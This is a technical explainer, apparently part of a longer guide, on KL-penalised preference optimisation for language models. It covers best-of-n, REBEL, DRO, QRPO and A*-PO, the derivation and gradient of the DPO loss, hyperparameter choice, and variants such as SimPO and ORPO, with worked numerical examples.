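The derivation uses each response's quantile $u$, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. If there are no ties, the quantile of a random response is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n responses has a quantile below $u$ only if all n do, which has probability $u^n$. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of a response at quantile $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ under best-of-n, which is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. If there are ties,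 the same argument applies once each response has a random tie-breaker. Removing the tie-breakers cannot increase the divergence, so the formula becomes an upper bound.

The limit is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. For n = 60,000, the largest value in the over-optimisation experiments described earlier, it is 10.0. The number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with the divergence from the reference policy, much as in importance sampling. In the one-in-a-million example, the best of 1,000 responses is of the rare kind only 0.1% of the time. Matching π*, which produces the rare kind 99.8% of the time, would take about 6.2 million samples per answer.

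Best-of-n can come close to π* but usually differs from it. In the three-response example, best-of-2 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36, with an expected reward of 1.11 and a divergence of 0.141. The optimal policy with the same divergence has β of about 1.54, probabilities of 0.28, 0.32 and 0.41, and an expected reward of 1.13. They differ because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses. Raising the reward of C from 2 to 10 would greatly change π* at a given β but leave the best-of-2 probabilities unchanged.

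According to *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), the best-of-n policy and the optimal KL-penalised policy coincide for one family of rewards, which in the notation used here has the form $b+\beta(n-1)\log u$ for any constant $b$. Dividing this reward by β and exponentiating gives $u^{n-1}$, the best-of-n weight, up to a constant. The match is exact for continuous distributions. For a uniform distribution over a finite vocabulary, the divergence between the two policies shrinks to zero as the vocabulary grows.

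Best-of-n requires n generations and n scores for every answer, while reinforcement learning does most of its computation once, during training. When n is small and use is occasional, few methods are simpler than best-of-n.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Best-of-n scores only finished responses. Sequential Monte Carlo, also known as particle filtering, uses the same number of samples but evaluates them as they are generated. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe the general procedure, which builds many samples in parallel, weights them as they grow, and occasionally replaces the whole set with a new one drawn in proportion to the weights. This copies samples with large weights and drops many with small ones.

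For a language model, the samples are partial responses. To target π*, the ideal weight after each stage is the factor by which the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over continuations changes, $Z(y_{\le t})/Z(y_{<t})$. In the three-choice example, each right choice has a probability of 1%, so about ten of 1,000 partial responses make the right first choice. With accurate weights, these fill nearly all the places in the next set, where about ten make the right second choice, and so on. The chance of losing every promising sample at a given stage is about 0.004%, whereas 1,000 ordinary samples would miss the one-in-a-million responses 99.9% of the time.

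The ideal weights are the averages that nobody can compute, so a practical method has to substitute estimates, such as scores from a process reward model. If the only available score comes at the end of the response, all the weights are equal until then, and the method reduces to sampling complete responses and reweighting them. Repeated copying can also leave final responses that share most of their text.

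### Regression on scored responses

Another approach is to turn the inverted formula into a regression problem, by training a policy $\pi_\theta$ to satisfy it for each scored response. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(r(x,y)-c(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $c(x)$ stands in for $\beta\log Z(x)$. If $c$ is exactly right, π* makes the loss zero, whichever distribution the responses come from. An old dataset will therefore do as well as fresh samples in principle, provided that it includes the responses that matter. The methods differ mainly in how they choose $c$.

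REBEL removes it by taking the difference between two responses, $y$ and $y'$, to the same prompt. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The baseline $\pi_t$ is the latest policy, not a fixed reference. In each round, REBEL collects new pairs, fits the reward differences and uses the resulting policy as the next baseline. Gao, Chang and colleagues show that approximating the regression's solution with one step of a standard method gives the natural policy gradient, an older reinforcement learning algorithm.

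They also prove that after $T$ rounds, the best policy found falls short of any comparison policy by at most the order of $\sqrt{1/T}+\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the regression on its own data, and $C$ is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability in the data. The method therefore avoids computing $Z$, but the bound still depends on how well the data covers the comparison policy's responses. If the comparison policy is π* in the one-in-a-million example and one response in each pair comes from the reference policy, $C$ is about 998,000, and $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 10⁻⁸ for the second term to fall to 0.1.

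When a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human-written ones 70.2% of the time, against 67.4% for PPO. REBEL's divergence from the starting model was slightly larger (29.0 against 27.2). At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL's win rate of 78.1% was about the same as a published PPO result of 77.6%. REBEL has no critic, but it needs two responses per prompt and processes both at once.

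### Learning the constant

Much feedback comes as one rating of one response, such as a thumbs-up, so there is no second response whose reward can be subtracted to cancel $c(x)$. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) proposes direct reward optimisation (DRO) for such data. DRO represents $c(x)$ by the output $V(x)$ of a second network and minimises the squared loss above over both the policy and $V(x)$.

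If the data cover every response that the reference policy can produce, the correct policy and the correct constant are provably the only ones that give zero loss. At zero loss, the policy's probability for each response is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-V)/\beta}$. Because these probabilities must sum to 1, $V$ must equal $\beta\log Z$.

That argument fails when some responses are missing from the data. If the data contains only A and C from the three-response example, any value of $V$ from 0.68 upwards can give zero loss at β = 1, with B taking the remaining probability. The true value is 1.03, but $V$ = 2.98 also gives zero loss and assigns B a probability of 90%.

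When each prompt has only one response, an even easier way to get zero loss is for the second network to predict that response's reward as $V(x)$ while the policy stays unchanged. DRO then learns only to the extent that the second network cannot fit each prompt separately and has to generalise across similar ones.

In experiments judged by Google's PaLM 2, DRO's responses were preferred to KTO's 63.4% of the time with a 770-million-parameter T5 model and 57.5% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter one. These are small models tested on one dataset, and the lead was smaller for the larger model. DRO generates no text during training, but its second network requires extra compute and seems to be necessary. When the policy and the value shared one network, the win rate against the starting model fell from 76.6% to 55.5%.

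How much an error in $c$ matters depends on where the responses come from. When the policy in training generates them, subtracting any number that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so a poor estimate makes the updates noisier but not biased. Richemond and colleagues point out that this does not hold for responses from any other source. Their bound on the resulting error in the policy is proportional to the error in $V$ times the largest value of $|1-\pi/\mu|$, where $\mu$ is the distribution of the data, so the bound is zero when $\mu$ and $\pi$ match.

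### Estimating the constant from samples

Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, use the same squared loss to train a reasoning model. Like REBEL, they renew the reference policy at each iteration. They draw $k$ responses to each prompt from it and estimate the constant as

$$c(x)=\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{r(x,y_j)/\beta}\Big).$$

They also found that the plain average of the $k$ rewards works well in practice, and justified it by noting that $\beta\log Z$ approaches the average reward as β grows. The gradient is then a policy gradient with the average reward as the baseline, plus a penalty on the squared log-ratio to the reference policy. The method requires $k$ generations per prompt in every iteration.

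At small β, the average reward is a poor approximation of the constant. If half the responses to a prompt are correct (reward 1) and half are wrong (reward 0), the average is 0.5, but at β = 0.1 the true constant is 0.93. Using the average instead makes the update smaller. The exact update would reduce the probability of a wrong answer from 50% to 0.0045%, while minimising the loss with the average reward reduces it to about 0.33%.

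That caution may be useful. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies this substitution and notes that estimating Z from the same few responses can be highly unstable when β is small, causing pathological updates. A less accurate constant that varies little between batches can be better for training than a noisy estimate of the right one.

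Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimate the constant only once. Their method, A\*-PO, draws eight responses to each training prompt from a fixed reference policy and applies the formula above. It then trains the policy with the squared loss on one fresh response per prompt. They compared it with other methods by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics:

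| Method | Training time (hours) | Peak memory | KL from reference | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.5 | 92.8% | 0.133 | 74.4% |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 77.8% | 0.172 | 73.2% |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 98.8% | 0.124 | 74.6% |
| A\*-PO | 11.0 | 76.6% | 0.078 | 76.2% |

The time for A\*-PO includes the time spent generating the eight initial responses. For smaller models, A\*-PO was about as accurate as the other methods and still the fastest. In a test with much longer reasoning, A\*-PO and PPO had nearly the same average accuracy, at 21.6% and 21.5%.

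The savings look real, but they are weak evidence that eight samples give a good estimate of Z. Brantley and colleagues estimate the constant with β = 0.5 but train with β = 0.001. For a prompt that the reference policy solves half the time, the estimate is typically about 0.72, while the true constant at β = 0.001 is 0.999. To make the loss zero, the policy would have to multiply the probability of a correct answer by about $e^{283}$, but the total probability of correct answers can at most double, so the regression never gets near its target. Because the responses come from the current policy, the regression behaves much like a policy gradient with a precomputed baseline, and that may be enough for the method to work.

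The theory behind A\*-PO assumes that the reference policy has some minimum chance of solving each problem. If that chance is 1%, all eight samples fail 92% of the time. The algorithm can optionally discard prompts whose samples all fail, which saves computation but also removes the problems the model might learn the most from.

### Choosing a reward with a known constant

Matrenok and colleagues start from the observation that Z depends only on how the rewards are distributed under the reference policy. If one knows the distribution, one can calculate Z without a sum over responses. Their method, quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), replaces each reward with its quantile $u$, as defined for best-of-n. Without ties, quantiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every prompt and every reward model, so

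$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

At β = 0.1, $Z$ is about 2,203 and the constant $\beta\log Z$ is 0.77. QRPO then minimises the squared loss with $u$ as the reward and this constant as $c$. It doesn't need pairs or a second network, and the responses can come from an existing dataset.

QRPO gets an exact constant by changing the problem, so that it maximises a response's quantile $u$ rather than its original reward. The optimal policy then multiplies the response's probability by $e^{u/\beta}/Z$, which is never much more than 1/β. At β = 0.1, the best response becomes only ten times as likely, and the divergence from the reference policy is 1.3 whatever the original rewards were. The best millionth of responses would have a total probability of about 0.001%, even if they were far better than the rest. This makes QRPO much less vulnerable to a few responses with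 implausibly high rewards, but it also gives up most of the benefit when a rare response really is much better.

QRPO's optimal policy resembles best-of-n sampling with n = 1/β + 1, which is 11 at β = 0.1. The match would be exact if the reward were the logarithm of the quantile u, because $e^{(\log u)/\beta}=u^{1/\beta}$. Matrenok and colleagues tried this reward in preliminary experiments and found slightly worse results.

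They trained 225 models with each method and picked the best on validation data. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on one dataset, QRPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 50.6%, compared with 46.3% to 49.2% for REBEL and two preference-based methods. After training on another dataset, QRPO's win rate was 49.8%, compared with 39.4% to 47.0% for the other methods. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, QRPO did about as well as the best of the others. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests that a program passes, the Llama model's average pass rate rose from 20.9% to 32.7% with QRPO and to 26.1% with REBEL.

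Because the constant is known exactly, only the quantiles need to be estimated. QRPO estimates them before training by generating between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt and counting how many score no higher than the training response. With a single reference response, the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1. More reference responses steadily improved the results when the training responses came from the reference model. When they came from a stronger model, one to three were enough, because most of the training responses scored near or above the top of the reference model's range.

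## How does the DPO loss follow, and what does a training step do?

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and the inverted formula expresses each reward through the optimal policy. Write $h_\pi(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for a policy's log-ratio, so that its implicit reward is $\beta h_\pi(x,y)$. Substituting the formula for both rewards gives

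$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\Big[\beta h_{\pi^*}(x,y_w)+\beta\log Z(x)\Big]-\Big[\beta h_{\pi^*}(x,y_l)+\beta\log Z(x)\Big].$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same number in each bracket and cancels. The probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is then

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta h_{\pi^*}(x,y_w)-\beta h_{\pi^*}(x,y_l)\Big).$$

Nobody knows π*, because it depends on the unknown reward behind people's choices. Rafailov and colleagues put the network in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place and adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss:

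$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-\beta h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\Big)\Big].$$

It is the reward-model loss from two-stage RLHF with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's output. There is no second stage, because a policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward. (Whether two-stage RLHF would reach the same policy depends on further conditions.)

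β log Z(x) also cancels for rankings of several responses, because under the Plackett–Luce model it drops out of every choice that makes up the ranking. In the three-response example, C comes first with probability 0.665 and B then beats A with probability 0.731, so the ranking C, B, A has probability 0.486 and a loss of 0.72. Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that practitioners use this version far less than the one for pairs.

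### The gradient

Write $m_\theta$ for the margin, the difference inside σ. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the reference policy is frozen, so only the two policy terms contribute to the gradient of the margin:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big)\Big].$$

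Training moves against this gradient. The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ is the weight. It equals the probability, according to the implicit reward, that a person would have chosen the rejected response. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair badly wrong, one half when the two are level, and close to 0 when the ranking is right by a wide margin. (An appendix of the DPO paper swaps the two responses inside σ, which would give the most weight to pairs already ranked correctly. The main text has the right sign.)

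The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ pushes up the probability of the preferred response, in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning on that response. The other term pushes down the probability of the rejected response in the same way. Every token in both responses gets the same weight, whether or not it affected the person's choice. But if the two responses begin with the same words, their contributions to the gradient from those words cancel.

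Without the weight, training would keep lowering the rejected response's log-probability, because a log-probability has no lower limit. Rafailov and colleagues tried an unweighted method that raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. On Reddit summaries, the model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" until it reached the length limit.

### One pair, worked through

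Take β = 0.1 and a pair with these log-probabilities:

| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −42 | −40 |
| Current policy | −41 | −43 |
| Log-ratio | 1 | −3 |
| Implicit reward | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4. Under the implicit reward, the recorded choice has probability σ(0.4) = 0.599, which gives a loss of −log 0.599 = 0.513 and a weight of 0.401. Multiplying the weight by β gives 0.040, which scales the gradient of each response's log-probability.

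When training starts, the policy equals the reference policy, so every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of log 2 = 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. If the next step from the current policy raised the preferred response's log-probability by 0.5 and lowered the other's by 0.5, the margin would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 and the loss would fall to 0.474. The margin would also be 0.4 if the preferred response had a log-probability of −45 and the other had −47, but the preferred response would then be less likely than under the reference policy.

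Suppose that 73% of labellers prefer the first response. The average push is then proportional to 0.73 σ(−m) − 0.27 σ(m), which is zero at m ≈ 1. At β = 0.1, this margin corresponds to a log-ratio difference of 10, which would raise the odds of the first response against the second from about 1:7 under the reference policy to about 3,000:1. At this β, the closed form therefore turns a moderate preference among people into a near-certain choice between the two responses. If the pair has only one label, no finite margin minimises its loss, so the push shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

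### The procedure in practice

In the original procedure, the reference policy writes two responses to each prompt and people choose between them. Most popular datasets are now synthetic, according to Lambert, with a strong model rating the outputs of other models. Around the end of 2024, the usual advice was to include some responses from the model being trained. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) instead supports the view that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than their source. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 took the preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

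Pairs like these fit the derivation poorly because, if the larger model's response always wins, the data contain no choice probabilities from which to recover a finite reward gap. The loss still works for telling good responses from bad ones, but the resulting log-ratio is hard to interpret as an estimate of anyone's reward.

The loss uses only two numbers from the frozen reference policy for each pair, so one can compute them all before training and remove the reference model from memory. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does this for the training and held-out pairs. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory.

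Each training step then takes a batch of pairs, runs the policy on both responses, sums the log-probabilities of the response tokens, excluding the prompt, and computes the margins, the loss and the gradient. The policy generates no text. Including the prompt tokens would add the same amount to both sums. That amount would cancel from the margin, but it would distort each response's implicit reward and change the loss in variants that divide by length.

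*Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025), two open recipes from the Allen Institute for AI, use such a variant, dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. Their values of β therefore look very different from those in the institute's earlier *OLMo* (2024). The table also includes the DPO baseline in *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on token weights, and the defaults in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source implementation.

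| Recipe | Loss | β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Standard | 0.1 (0.5 for summaries) | 10⁻⁶ |
| *OLMo* | Standard | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *Tulu 3* | Length-normalised | 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *Olmo 3* | Length-normalised | 5 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ |
| *GAW-PO* | Standard | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Hugging Face | Standard | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |

A length-normalised β of 5 is equivalent to a standard β of 0.1 when both responses have 50 tokens, and to 0.01 when both have 500. Length normalisation therefore gives long responses a smaller effective β than short ones. The KL-penalised objective uses the same β for all responses, so strictly, the loss in these two recipes no longer follows from it.

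DPO uses very low learning rates. In the OLMo recipe, the rate for DPO is a quarter of that for supervised fine-tuning. Lambert says DPO caught on only after people had found the right data and worked out how low the learning rate had to be.

Copying β and the learning rate from another DPO setup is risky. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of the two. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations were about 295 Elo points apart, equivalent to the best model winning 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. The worst settings made the model worse than it was before training. For the two largest models, the best settings on one dataset were the worst of nine on another. They trained each combination only once, so some differences may be noise, but probably not ones this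 large.

Hugging Face's implementation logs the loss, the average implicit reward of the preferred and of the rejected responses, the average margin, and the accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. For the pair above, these would be 0.513, 0.1, −0.3, 0.4 and 100%. It also logs the responses' log-probabilities, which show whether the preferred responses are becoming more or less likely.

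The loss on held-out pairs is a poor way to choose settings. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, the settings with the lowest such loss scored 0.62 on average for chat quality, on a scale from 0 for the best combination to 1 for the worst. Short trial runs were more useful, since the ranking of settings on all benchmarks together after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90.

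### When the reference policy did not write the responses

Developers often use public preference pairs that came from a model they don't have. To bring the reference policy closer to that model, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the available model on the preferred responses, then using the result as both the starting point and the reference policy. They did this for Anthropic's dialogue data, starting from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to Thinking Machines' training service, still recommends a light round of supervised fine-tuning or collecting pairs from the model being trained.

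The algebra doesn't require this, because Z(x) cancels for any reference policy that gives both responses some probability, whoever wrote them. The advice matters because the loss constrains the policy only on the responses in the data. If the policy would almost never generate anything like them, the loss does little to constrain what it does generate.

A different mismatch arises when the reference policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call such pairs pessimistic. Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy's log-probability is 3 lower for the preferred response than for the rejected one. If training narrows this gap to 1, the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability, but the DPO margin is already 2 and the weight has fallen to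 0.119, which the paper calls "premature satisfaction". On UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, about 45% of pairs were pessimistic even for a reference model that had already been through preference training.

Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), treats the reference policy as neutral on pessimistic pairs. The worked pair above is pessimistic, since its reference log-probabilities are −42 and −40. HyPO would replace their difference of −2 with 0, which lowers the margin from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises the weight from 0.401 to 0.450.

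With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and otherwise identical settings, the preferred response was the more likely of the two in 60.4% of held-out pairs with HyPO, compared with 55.9% with DPO. HyPO's responses also won 55.9% of direct comparisons. The full method, which adds a stronger reference model and a fixed extra margin, beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points across four benchmark scores for Llama models. The change to pessimistic pairs accounted for 4.7 of those points.

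The diagnosis is less convincing than the results. At β = 0.1, the gap in their example would reduce the weight only to 0.450. A gap ten times as large, which is possible with long responses, would reduce it to 0.119. More importantly, the fading is partly a consequence of the KL penalty. If the reference margin is −30 and β = 0.1, π* also gives the rejected response a higher probability unless the reward gap exceeds 3. HyPO therefore changes the objective and doesn't just optimise the old one better. Total log-probability also falls with length, so if preferred responses tend to be longer, many pairs will be pessimistic for that reason alone.

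Yuan, Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that HyPO trains harder on mislabelled pairs when the reference policy gives the rejected response the higher probability.

Another approach is to update the reference policy during training. Hugging Face's implementation has an option to replace the reference policy's parameters with a mixture of 60% current policy and 40% old reference, every 512 steps by default. As with the repeated updates discussed earlier, changing the reference lets the policy move further from the starting model. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that the policy diverged more from the starting model with this method than with ordinary DPO.

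### Why β does not set the KL divergence

In DPO, β would set the KL distance if the data determined the reward of every response and training reached the exact minimum. Lambert's statement that β sets this distance explicitly, because training steps exactly to the solution for that β, depends on both conditions. An actual run does not compute the KL divergence, because that would require responses from the current policy, and DPO generates none. Hugging Face's implementation does not log the divergence, so anyone who wants to know it has to generate responses and measure it.

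β affects the policy only through the loss on the recorded pairs. If the data for the three-response example compare only A and C, then π* and the earlier policy that gives B a probability of 90% have the same loss at β = 1. But the divergence from the reference policy is 0.32 for π* and 0.84 for the other.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, explain what DPO does restrain. Write ρ for the difference between the two log-ratios, so that the margin is βρ. Near the start of training, when ρ is small,

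$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)\approx\log 2-\frac{\beta\rho}{2}+\frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}.$$

The middle term rewards a larger gap between the two responses, and the squared term penalises it. A KL penalty has the gradient of a similar squared term, but averaged over responses that the policy itself produces, whereas DPO averages over the dataset. The two penalties agree well while the policy is close to the reference policy and less well once it has moved away. In summarisation experiments, the divergence at a fixed β also depended on how long training ran, and runs with β = 0.01 easily moved far enough for quality to fall.

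β changes the speed of training too, because it multiplies the gradient. Take one pair with a 73% preference, and let plain gradient descent adjust ρ directly for 1,000 steps of size 1:

| β | ρ after 1,000 steps | ρ at the minimum of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.23 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 |

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, reports that at a fixed learning rate, the policy hardly moves when β is very small, moves furthest at an intermediate value, and moves less again when β is large. A very small β permits the largest departure from the reference policy, but the gradient is too weak to produce it. Tang and colleagues didn't see the policy move less at small β, even at 0.01. The optimiser may explain the difference, since the Adam family, which most recipes use, rescales gradients by their recent size and so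 should cancel much of the effect of a weak gradient.

Kruzhilov also finds that runs with nearly identical loss curves can differ several-fold in KL divergence. The loss depends only on the product βρ, so a loss of 0.513 corresponds to a log-ratio difference ρ of 4 at β = 0.1 but 40 at β = 0.01. In practice, β, the learning rate and the length of training together determine how far the policy moves.

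### Losses that leave the derivation

Some variants also express the reward in terms of the policy and replace only the logistic loss, so they no longer maximise the Bradley–Terry likelihood. Tang and colleagues show that IPO uses a squared loss, $(\beta\rho-1)^2$, and SLiC a hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-\beta\rho)$. They prove that the policy that exactly minimises any such loss is the optimal KL-penalised policy for a reward that minimises the same loss when fitted directly.

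*SimPO* (2024) drops the reference policy. Its loss, as *RainbowPO* (2024) writes it, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)\Big],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a target margin by which the preferred response should win.

Suppose the preferred response in the worked pair has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 60. The average log-probability per token is −41/40 = −1.03 for the preferred response and −43/60 = −0.72 for the rejected one, so SimPO scores the rejected response higher. *GAW-PO* uses β = 10 and γ = 3 for its SimPO baseline. With these settings, the number inside σ is −6.1, the loss is 6.1 and the weight is 0.998. DPO's weight for the same pair was only 0.401, because DPO scores responses relative to the reference policy and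 already scores the preferred one higher.

The argument for SimPO is that a model generates text without a reference policy, so training should compare the likelihoods used in generation. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* notes that DPO's implicit reward often ranks two responses differently than their likelihoods do. But SimPO ranks responses by likelihood per token, not by the probability of the whole response. In the example, SimPO ranks the preferred response lower even though it is the more probable of the two as a whole.

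The memory saving is a weaker argument than it seems. *SimPO* concedes in a footnote that DPO can use as little memory if the implementation runs the reference model separately, though this was not standard practice at the time.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) also has no reference policy. For each response, it computes $p$, the exponential of the average log-probability per token, and then compares the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, of the two responses. It adds an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response. *RainbowPO* proves that ORPO's comparison term is never larger than a SimPO-style loss with no target margin and with $1/(1-p_l)$ in place of β, where $p_l$ is the value of $p$ for the rejected response.

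Neither loss follows from the KL-penalised objective, since neither depends on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The closest objective is one with an entropy bonus, which is what the KL penalty becomes, up to a constant, if the reference policy gives every response the same probability. The implicit reward is then β log π plus a constant. With γ = 0 and responses of equal length, SimPO's loss is exactly DPO's loss for that uniform reference policy, with β divided by the length. This equivalence fails under length normalisation when the lengths differ, and it also fails when the target margin γ is positive. With a positive γ, the probabilities that the loss assigns to the two possible choices add up to less than 1, so they no longer form a model of how people choose.

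The closed form therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy trained with SimPO or ORPO stays near the starting model. In SimPO, only the low learning rate and short training keep it there. ORPO's supervised term keeps the policy close to the preferred responses in the data rather than to a reference policy.

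## When does DPO reach the same policy as reward modelling followed by RL?

Two-stage RLHF and DPO fit the same comparisons with the same loss, one through a separate reward model and the other through the policy's own implicit reward. If the optimisation is exact, both end at π* for the reward behind people's choices when four conditions hold:

- People choose between responses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.
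- Enough people label each pair to reveal the preference probability.
- The comparisons connect all the responses to a prompt, directly or through other responses.
- The policy can be any distribution over responses, and the reward model can express any reward.

In the three-response example, the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, so people prefer B to A 73% of the time and C to B 73% of the time. Those two probabilities fix the reward gap in each pair at 1. The gap between A and C is the sum of those two gaps, so nobody has to compare A with C. Both methods then reach the π* calculated earlier.

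### Agreement without Bradley–Terry preferences

DPO and reward modelling followed by RL can reach the same policy even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They show that the reward-model loss of any reward equals the DPO loss of the policy that is optimal for it, because that policy's log-ratios reproduce the reward gaps. If some policy had a lower DPO loss than the two-stage policy, its implicit reward, for which it is optimal, would fit the comparisons better than the best-fitting reward, which is impossible. The proof assumes that a best-fitting reward with finite values exists.

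The two methods can agree and both be wrong. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting rewards are equal, and both methods return the reference policy. If the data leave out the comparison between C and A, the fitted reward for A is 0.85 higher than for B, which is 0.85 higher than for C, so both methods favour A. Leaving out the comparison between A and B instead would make both favour B.

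When Bradley–Terry does hold, the mix of pairs matters much less. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) note in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that the optimum can then be independent of how the responses were sampled. In online DPO, the policy being trained generates the responses. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that, under Bradley–Terry, the gradient of this method is zero at the two-stage solution, as it is for ordinary DPO.

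### When every label looks certain

Suppose 80% of people prefer one response to another. The odds are 4 to 1, so the reward gap is log 4, or 1.39, and π* multiplies the reference policy's odds by $4^{1/\beta}$. At β = 1 this factor is 4. At β = 0.1, a common setting, it is $4^{10}$, or about a million. Two-stage RLHF and DPO have the same target here, so the extreme ratio comes from the objective they share.

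Small errors in the estimated preference have large effects at this β. If the 80% came from eight labellers out of ten, seven out of ten would have made the factor about 4,800, and nine out of ten would have made it 3.5 billion.

With one label per pair, as in many datasets, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and so is the factor, whatever β is. A few more labels don't reliably fix this. If each labeller has an 80% chance of preferring one response, three labellers will still all make the same choice 52% of the time. More generally, no finite reward fits best if some group of responses never loses to a response outside the group, because raising the whole group's rewards always lowers the loss.

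Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the way the objective values preferences. They write a general objective,

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where μ is the policy that produced the responses in the dataset and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Bradley–Terry holds and Ψ is the log-odds, $\log(q/(1-q))$, this is the usual RLHF objective apart from a constant. Log-odds have no upper limit, so raising a preference from 99% to 99.6% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 73%. As preferences approach certainty, the KL penalty loses its influence.

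Two-stage RLHF should have the same problem, since an exactly fitted reward model would also have infinite gaps. Azar and colleagues suggest that it is more robust in practice because real reward models underfit. Developers regularise them, which keeps their gaps finite. If the fitted gap is 2, for example, π* multiplies the reference policy's odds by 7.4 at β = 1 but by only 1.6 at β = 4, so the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

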